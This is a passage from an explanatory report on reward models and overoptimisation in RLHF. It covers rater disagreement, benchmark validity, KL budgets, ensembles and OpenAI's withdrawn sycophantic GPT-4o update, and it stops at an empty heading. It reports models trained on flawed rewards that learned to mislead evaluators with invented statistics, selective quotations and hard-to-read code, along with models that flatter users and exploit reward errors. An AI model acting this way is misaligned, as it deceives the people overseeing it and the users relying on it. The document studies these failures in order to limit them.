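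The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that raters will choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88 per cent. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1, so a single score means nothing by itself.

Fitting adjusts the model to reduce its average loss over all the comparisons. For one comparison, the loss is

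log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |

A confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one, while widening a gap that is already correct gains little.

The formula assumes that one score per response can account for everybody's choices. Suppose three out of four raters prefer response A to response B. If the developer counts all four votes, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is about 1.1, where the formula predicts the observed 75 per cent. But many developers keep only the majority's choice. The loss on that pair then keeps falling as the gap widens, which pushes the model towards certainty on a question that divided the raters. Even the 75 per cent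 could mean either that a quarter of people firmly want B or that everybody finds the choice close.

### Disagreement between raters

Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred different responses in 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They read samples of these pairs to find out why the raters disagreed. Length played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. Other disagreements came from formatting or from prompts with more than one sensible reading. Factual errors and garbled output played a part in only 14 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample.

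More comparisons usually let developers optimise further before the true reward falls, but they would not remove such disagreements, which come from differences in what raters want rather than from carelessness. Standard reward models also fail to detect these disagreements. On pairs where the raters agreed, a leading reward model called Skywork gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84 per cent. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, it still gave one response 76 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' reward model, which predicts a spread of ratings instead of a single score, was considerably better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

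### Where the judgements come from

Paid raters are the natural choice for judgements that require care, because developers can train them, give them detailed instructions and pay them more for correct answers. But they often lack expert knowledge. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) notes that existing scoring models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best human annotations still improve them. Experts who will judge long texts are hard to hire.

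Users' votes are cheaper and come from people who have a real question. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 of these votes, from 6,120 people, in more than 121 languages. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down in an ordinary chat takes even less effort, but it rates a single response with no alternative for comparison, and only some users click. Both signals record whether someone liked an answer at the time, so they miss later harms and errors the user didn't notice. OpenAI used thumbs data as an extra reward in a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update because it flattered users.

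A language model can grade responses by a rubric (a list of criteria) or by written principles, as in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A rubric lets developers score accuracy and tone separately instead of asking for one overall preference. The criteria need clear definitions, though, and Gehrmann points out that even "hallucination rate" has no agreed meaning. He also cites two studies in which more detailed instructions made little difference to how well a model performed as a judge. This suggests that a judge's grades depend largely on standards it learned in training rather than on the rubric. Developers can correct some of a judge's errors with a sample of human labels, but this brings back part of the cost of human labelling.

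Automatic checks, such as unit tests, are objective but narrow, and they also make mistakes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) notes that a mathematics checker may misread a correct answer.

Developers must also decide how much to reward partial success. Shang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two formal constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. They compared a reward of half a point for each constraint satisfied with a stricter reward of one point only when both were satisfied. When the untrained model satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward taught it both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, half points succeeded and the stricter reward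 failed, so a developer would have to test both.

### When training exploits the raters' mistakes

Raters and the models that imitate them have well-known weaknesses. Gehrmann's survey lists studies in which reward models or AI judges preferred longer answers, more confident-sounding answers, and good style over good content. Some judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Models trained on human preferences also learn to agree with the user's existing beliefs, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Length is a poor guide to correctness. In tests by Frick and colleagues, a baseline that favours longer responses picked the correct answer 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

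Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a policy on rewards with such weaknesses affects the raters. In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests themselves.

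The team then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The researchers checked the answers using readers without a time limit and the programs using much larger sets of tests. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct.

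| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although hardly any more of them were correct. The reading model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics or selected quotations and to argue more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. Its faulty programs could pass all of these tests, even though the model had never seen them.

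When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less, so the flawed reward was responsible rather than reinforcement learning in general. The exact percentages may not apply today, since both models had only seven billion parameters and three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length. But the same problem could occur with better models and raters who have more time, as long as the reward misses some of the same errors as the raters.

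AI judges that write out their reasons before choosing can have a related problem, in that they reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that compares two replies to someone whose presentation went terribly. It correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. The researchers measured how often a judge's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation. On one benchmark the rate was 45 per cent for a small Qwen model and 12 per cent for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, at 6 per cent, but that figure is probably too low because Gemini also wrote the reference explanations and did the matching.

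To see how this affects training, Lai and colleagues built two versions of a judge, one rewarded for correct verdicts and the other only for correct verdicts backed by sound reasons. They then used each judge to train the same policy. Before this training, the policy averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks. It reached 57.6 with the first judge and 59.7 with the second.

### Testing a reward model before using it

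The usual test is to hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the reward model agrees with the raters. Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 standardise this test. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The prompts cover areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. One group contains prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several right answers. A good reward model should score every right answer above the wrong ones without strongly favouring red over green. When Malik and colleagues published the benchmark in 2025, the best reward model averaged 84 per cent but scored only 66 per cent on following precise instructions.

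A benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how good a policy the reward model will produce. To test whether benchmark scores do this, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, each with a different reward model. The chat model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers took the response that the reward model scored highest as the preferred one and drew another as the rejected one. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy directly on such pairs. In September 2024 they put the nine models on Chatbot Arena under coded names, along with some untuned models, and collected 12,190 votes from users.

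Four of the nine tuned models were no better than the untuned model, which scored 1178 on the Arena's scale. The best scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap at which users would prefer the best to the worst about 56 per cent of the time. Larger reward models were not reliably better. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring tuned model, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters did better than one with 20 billion from the same family.

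The researchers compared these results with measurements they had made on the reward models beforehand and published as a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. The best predictor was accuracy on individual human votes, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. They also measured how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 well-known chatbots matched the voters' ranking, but this had almost no correlation with the outcome. Averaging over thousands of votes can hide errors on the individual pairs that the policy trains on. Scores on the original RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the outcome.

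Nine reward models are very few for such conclusions. With nine points, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried dozens of combinations of metric and category, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to chance. In this experiment, DPO was also a less severe test of a reward model than reinforcement learning, because the reward model labelled a fixed set of responses once and training could not lead the policy to other responses that the reward model misjudged.

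### Why accuracy can mislead

In later experiments with reinforcement learning, the link between accuracy and results was weaker. Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models by *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model writes several responses (16 in this case) and the reward model selects one. RewardBench 2 scores predicted the quality of the selected responses well, with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 per cent on the benchmark produced almost equally good ones. Some of the top scorers hardly helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own base model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

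This is partly because accuracy measures only the order of the scores. Best-of-N uses only the order, since it keeps the highest-scoring response, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps. Razin and colleagues prove that training must be slow when the policy's likely responses get similar scores (all between 0.50 and 0.52, say), even if the order is perfect. To check this, they compressed the scores of their gold reward, the trusted score that stands for the target, without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy more slowly than models that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's responses correctly. The best reward model for one policy may therefore be a poor choice for another, if it gives that policy's typical responses nearly the same score. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where an inaccurate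 reward model is more likely to make the true reward level off or fall.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes as equally bad, but Shang and colleagues show mathematically that some do no harm and a few even help. In their simplest case, the push that training gives a response is its current probability multiplied by the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer (scored 1) 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 20 per cent of the time and bad ones (−1) otherwise. The average score is −0.62, so the excellent answer gets a push of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the mediocre one gets 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent one would become more likely.

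Shang and colleagues used this idea to design a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes among responses scoring below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and found that the new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version of accuracy correlated with improvement above 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

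A reward model can also be accurate for bad reasons. Lai and colleagues compared two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They trained the same policy with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's results on other tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. On one of the benchmarks, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, against 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Across all the judges they tried, a score that required both a correct verdict and sound reasons correlated at more than 0.9 with the policy's final quality, while accuracy alone correlated at less than 0.4. Lai and colleagues had only a handful of judges, including some they had trained to do well on this score, so the 0.9 needs confirmation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark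 for individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores match training results more closely than those of earlier benchmarks.

### Comparing reward models with specialised metrics

Long before reward models, researchers in translation and summarisation built automatic metrics to grade a system's output. Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models do the same job but that their developers ignore each other's work, with fewer than 10 per cent of citations crossing between the fields. He ran two small experiments to see what they lose by this.

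The first used difficult translation pairs from a multilingual reward-model benchmark, in which the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, with the two best language models on that test. From English into Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4o and 79 per cent for Aya Expanse, which has 32 billion parameters. From English into German, it came within a point of the better of the two. It did worse than both on translations into English, scoring 59 per cent on Chinese texts against 77 per cent for GPT-4o. The small metric is therefore a strong baseline for some languages, but could not simply replace the larger models.

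For the second experiment, Gehrmann asked several large models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether an article supported its summary. He gave them the same instructions as the human annotators and used 7,793 summaries in several languages. A metric trained for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels, and none of the large models exceeded 0.50. The metric had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same collection. Some of the labels may also be wrong.

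The large models matched the human label on 70 to 74 per cent of summaries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89 per cent. These two models must therefore have differed from the human label in the same way on more than a fifth of the summaries. A developer who used one to check the other would have found only about a fifth of the other's errors.

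## Deciding how far to optimise against a reward model

Every reward model has errors, so developers must decide how far to optimise against one. If they stop too early, the policy learns less than it could from the raters' comparisons. Going too far leads to *overoptimisation*, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the true result gets worse. To choose a stopping point, developers first need to measure how much optimisation has taken place.

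### KL divergence and best-of-n sampling

The usual measure of how far optimisation has gone is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy π from the starting model π₀. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the trained policy writes. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained policy favours responses that used to be rare. For example, if the starting model is equally likely to give either of two replies and training raises the probability of one to 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A *KL budget* is a limit on this divergence.

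The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training because the reward model only selects one of n responses. The divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If a response scores higher than a fraction u of everything the starting model might write, picking the best of n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected responses gives the formula. For n = 16 the result is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909 nats. Sampling about 62 times as many responses therefore multiplies the divergence by only about 3.2.

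Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the formula gives an upper limit. Divergence is lower than this if the model often gives the same response. If the highest-scoring response already has a 10 per cent chance of appearing, best-of-n's divergence cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however large n is.

### The 2022 measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation in language models. Human ratings at every stage of every run would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90 per cent of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.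 They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the proxy's favourite was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, its favourite was a response about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Results on single prompts are erratic, and with 30,000 responses the favourite was a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. Averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves are:

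- best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α determines the early rise and β the later loss, and each method has its own values. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping at half the ideal KL loses about 9 per cent of the greatest possible gain, and going to twice the ideal loses about 17 per cent, so a moderate error in the budget does little harm. Gao and colleagues chose this curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

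Larger reward models had a smaller β, while under reinforcement learning α hardly changed with size, so the peak was higher and came at a larger KL. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Policy changes unrelated to the reward can add to the divergence, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. A KL limit that works for best-of-n therefore can't be reused for reinforcement learning without adjustment.

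In the 2022 work, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the researchers found no clean formula for the effect. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did no better than training for one, but using four times as many comparisons helped considerably.

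### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing formula. They imagine a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these responses suitable. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards, and a KL budget of K. They prove that no policy can then have an expected gain over the starting model greater than

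σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula combines two limits. First, a policy that stays within K nats of the starting model can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). Second, the data are limited, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit any given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The best of 2pM draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 ln(2pM)), which grows very slowly as M increases.

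The table shows the data limit for p = 0.01. The last column gives the n at which best-of-n sampling would use the KL budget in the second column.

| Comparisons M | ln(1 + 2pM), in nats | Upper limit on the gain | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.11 | 2.87σ | 165 |
| 30,000 | 6.40 | 3.58σ | 1,630 |
| 300,000 | 8.70 | 4.17σ | 16,300 |
| 3,000,000 | 11.00 | 4.69σ | 163,000 |

Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the limit by only about 12 per cent.

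The two limits meet at K = ln(1 + 2pM), which gives developers a practical rule for setting the budget. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused. Beyond this point, the data cannot support any further gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing the budget in step with ln(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, a developer can raise the budget by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means sampling ten times as many responses.

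This rule is hard to use to set a first budget, because nobody knows p, which represents how well comparisons made on some prompts carry over to others. The three researchers call it a stylised measure. If p were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the budget for 300,000 comparisons would drop from 8.70 to 6.40 nats. The gain they prove achievable also stops growing earlier, at about ln(p√(2M)), which is only 2.05 nats for the same number of comparisons with p at 0.01. Even with p known, the theory therefore leaves a range from best-of-20 to best-of-16,300. A developer would do better to locate the peak once with a trusted measure, then use the formulas to adjust the budget as the data grows, by 1.2 to 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase.

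### Testing the formula

To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from users of the Arena website, sampled 600 responses to each from a small chat model, and had the gold model compare the responses in 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they then found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

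For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for one based on √M and 57.1 per cent for one based on M. The √(ln M) curve still explained at least 94.7 per cent when the researchers used larger proxies, replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, or randomly reversed a third of the labels.

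These results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on ln M, without the square root, explained 99.0 per cent of the variation in the first test and fitted slightly better than the square-root curve in two of the noisy tests. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M. The square root predicted significantly better for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. The fits also concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so the rule for the budget depends mainly on the theory. The researchers did not train a policy or use human judgements.

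### How close real methods come to the KL limit

The σ√(2K) limit assumes normally distributed rewards. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact gain for any distribution. If λ is the strength of the penalty on KL and π is the best policy under that penalty, the gain in reward is

λ × [KL(π from π₀) + KL(π₀ from π)].

For normally distributed rewards this is again σ√(2K), so the two results agree in that case. The exact version has the practical advantage that a developer can use it to estimate the whole curve of gain against KL before any training, from about 1,000 sampled responses per prompt.

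Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this curve with real methods on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying safely to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every KL. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short of it, even with the best settings from an extensive search. This fits the 2022 finding that reinforcement learning needs more KL. But the curve measures gain on the reward model's score, so a method that follows it closely may also efficiently exploit the reward model's mistakes.

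### KL penalties and early stopping

In reinforcement learning, developers usually limit how far a model diverges from the original by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty for a response y is λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to y, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to sum to one. A weak penalty can therefore greatly magnify the reward model's errors. If the reward model scores a bad response one point too high, the error multiplies that response's odds against a correctly scored one by 2.7 when λ is 1, but by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect exactly in a small artificial example where the proxy overrates some rare,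 poor outputs. As the penalty weakens, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40.

A KL penalty may help no more than stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance from the initial policy but left the gold score unchanged. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation completely with a single reward model, and the policy then improved much less.

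Early stopping is simpler, since the developer only has to save copies of the policy during training and keep the best one. But identifying the best copy requires a trusted measure of quality. Choosing a penalty also requires one, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same response. The developer can average their scores or combine them pessimistically, so that a response scores well only if the models agree. Coste and colleagues tried two pessimistic rules. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score, while uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average.

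Suppose four reward models give a bad response 2 points and a fifth mistakenly gives it 7, while all five give a better response 2.5 points. The bad response has the higher average, 3 points to 2.5. Worst-case scoring, which counts only the lowest score, puts it behind, 2 points to 2.5. Subtracting half the variance from the average also puts it behind, because its scores have a variance of 4, which leaves it with 1 point, while the better response keeps its 2.5.

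Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of them to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but neither pessimistic rule did. Under reinforcement learning, pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of the penalty needed with a single reward model, prevented it with no noticeable loss of performance.

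Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with reward models trained on human preferences. They compared a single reward model with ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, and with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. They used each to choose summaries by best-of-n. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary above the starting model's summary in 85.3 per cent of cases with the single reward model, 87.3 per cent with the first kind of ensemble and 90 per cent with the second.

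Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared weaknesses. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50 per cent, compared with roughly 8 per cent in the human preference data. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled the length of their summaries and copied more of the original post. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

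### Why averaging helps, and when it stops helping

In a 2026 theoretical paper, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if reward models have independent errors that average out to zero, a policy trained on their average score approaches the result of training on the gold reward. The shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for n reward models, so quadrupling the number of models halves the upper bound on the shortfall. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover systematic bias, such as every model favouring lists.

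Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, allow for shared errors. If each of J judges has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then the variance of their average error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

Adding judges shrinks the first term but not the second, which approaches ρ. With four judges and a correlation of 0.5, the variance drops to 62.5 per cent of a single judge's, and adding more equally correlated judges cannot bring it below 50 per cent. Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of four real reward models reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would.

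They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives a response one point too many, the scores are the same as if the response were one point better. Pessimistic rules depend on disagreement between judges, so they miss such errors too. On 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each, choosing the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer 10.0 per cent of the time. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring both reached 10.8 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. This was a weak test of the rules, because the model writing the answers was right only 3 per cent of the time.

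An experiment that used real answers instead of a gold model found a similar result. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four language models as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with further training while the reward continued to rise.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

The developer can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. In each round, raters compare responses from the latest policy, and the developer trains a new reward model and optimises the policy against it. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict that dividing a run of total length d into k rounds would raise the final score by β × d × ln k, so each extra round would help less than the one before.

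*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

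Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best. Part of that advantage came from having more data, but fresh comparisons also helped by themselves. Reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons did much better than the first reward model, even though they were trained on no more comparisons than it was.

Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the policy from the original model in each round. When they continued from the previous policy instead, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. A developer who plans to continue from an existing policy therefore has more reason to stop early.

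The studies of these safeguards used different models and measures, so we can't rank them by their percentages. But fresh comparisons, unlike the other safeguards, add information about the target. If a policy starts turning everything into lists, raters can see the lists and mark them down. Penalties and early stopping only limit how far the policy exploits the reward model's error, and an ensemble trained on the old comparisons may share that error. Fresh comparisons also require the most human work, so a developer might use a small penalty and an ensemble within each round, and collect new comparisons between rounds.

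### The gold model is also a proxy

Most of these measurements depend on a gold model that is itself a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their curves show the gap between a small reward model and a large one, not the gap between the large one and human intent. If both models overrate long answers, the gold score will keep rising after people have begun to find the answers tedious, so stopping at its peak would mean stopping too late.

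Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this. Their main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the models it checked. When they used a separate language model that had not seen those data, they found more reward hacking, with win rates falling at high KL.

A gold model's errors can also distort the comparison between safeguards. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the gold score looks exactly like an error shared by every judge in an ensemble, so researchers may blame the ensemble for the gold model's mistakes. When they compared two candidate gold models from different families, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For open-ended chat, a KL budget chosen with one gold model could therefore be quite wrong when measured with another.

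## Tracing a faulty reward signal in a deployed model

Researchers who study overoptimisation in the laboratory usually know which reward is faulty, because they built it, and they have a gold score that they can use to tell when training has gone too far. A company that has deployed a model may notice only that the model has started to behave oddly. The cause could be a reward signal, the training text, the instructions that the product places before each conversation, or stored information about the user. OpenAI has published two investigations that began with odd behaviour and traced it back to a reward. Anthropic started with the reward, training models on rewards it knew to be faulty to see what else would change.

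### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it called them geniuses. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

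The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback and memory and to add fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI tests many such adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

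Changes that pass separately can fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.6 points above a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.7 points higher. If the developer adds one new signal with a quarter of the total weight, the frank reply still leads by 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.7, or about 0.28 points. If the developer adds both, each with a quarter of the weight, the flattering reply leads by 0.05 points, and training starts to reinforce flattery.

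Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs clicks and that the policy overoptimised against it. OpenAI did not describe the signal in that much detail. Lambert also quotes John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. Thumbs clicks always come from the person who wrote the prompt, but hired raters may judge responses to other people's prompts.

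None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day. But the A/B test was unlikely to expose the fault, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward.

The only warning came from staff who talked to the model. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off and worried about its tone, but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper instead that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update. Lambert thinks researchers easily make this mistake because their work trains them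 to trust what they can measure.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality faults, as reasons to block a launch. Testers' impressions can now be enough to stop a release even when the A/B results look good.

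OpenAI's explanation changed within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and on 2 May OpenAI described the combination of changes. The two explanations are compatible, but OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. The signal may not have been the only cause. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have caused the flattery in that earlier version.

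### Why OpenAI's models mentioned goblins

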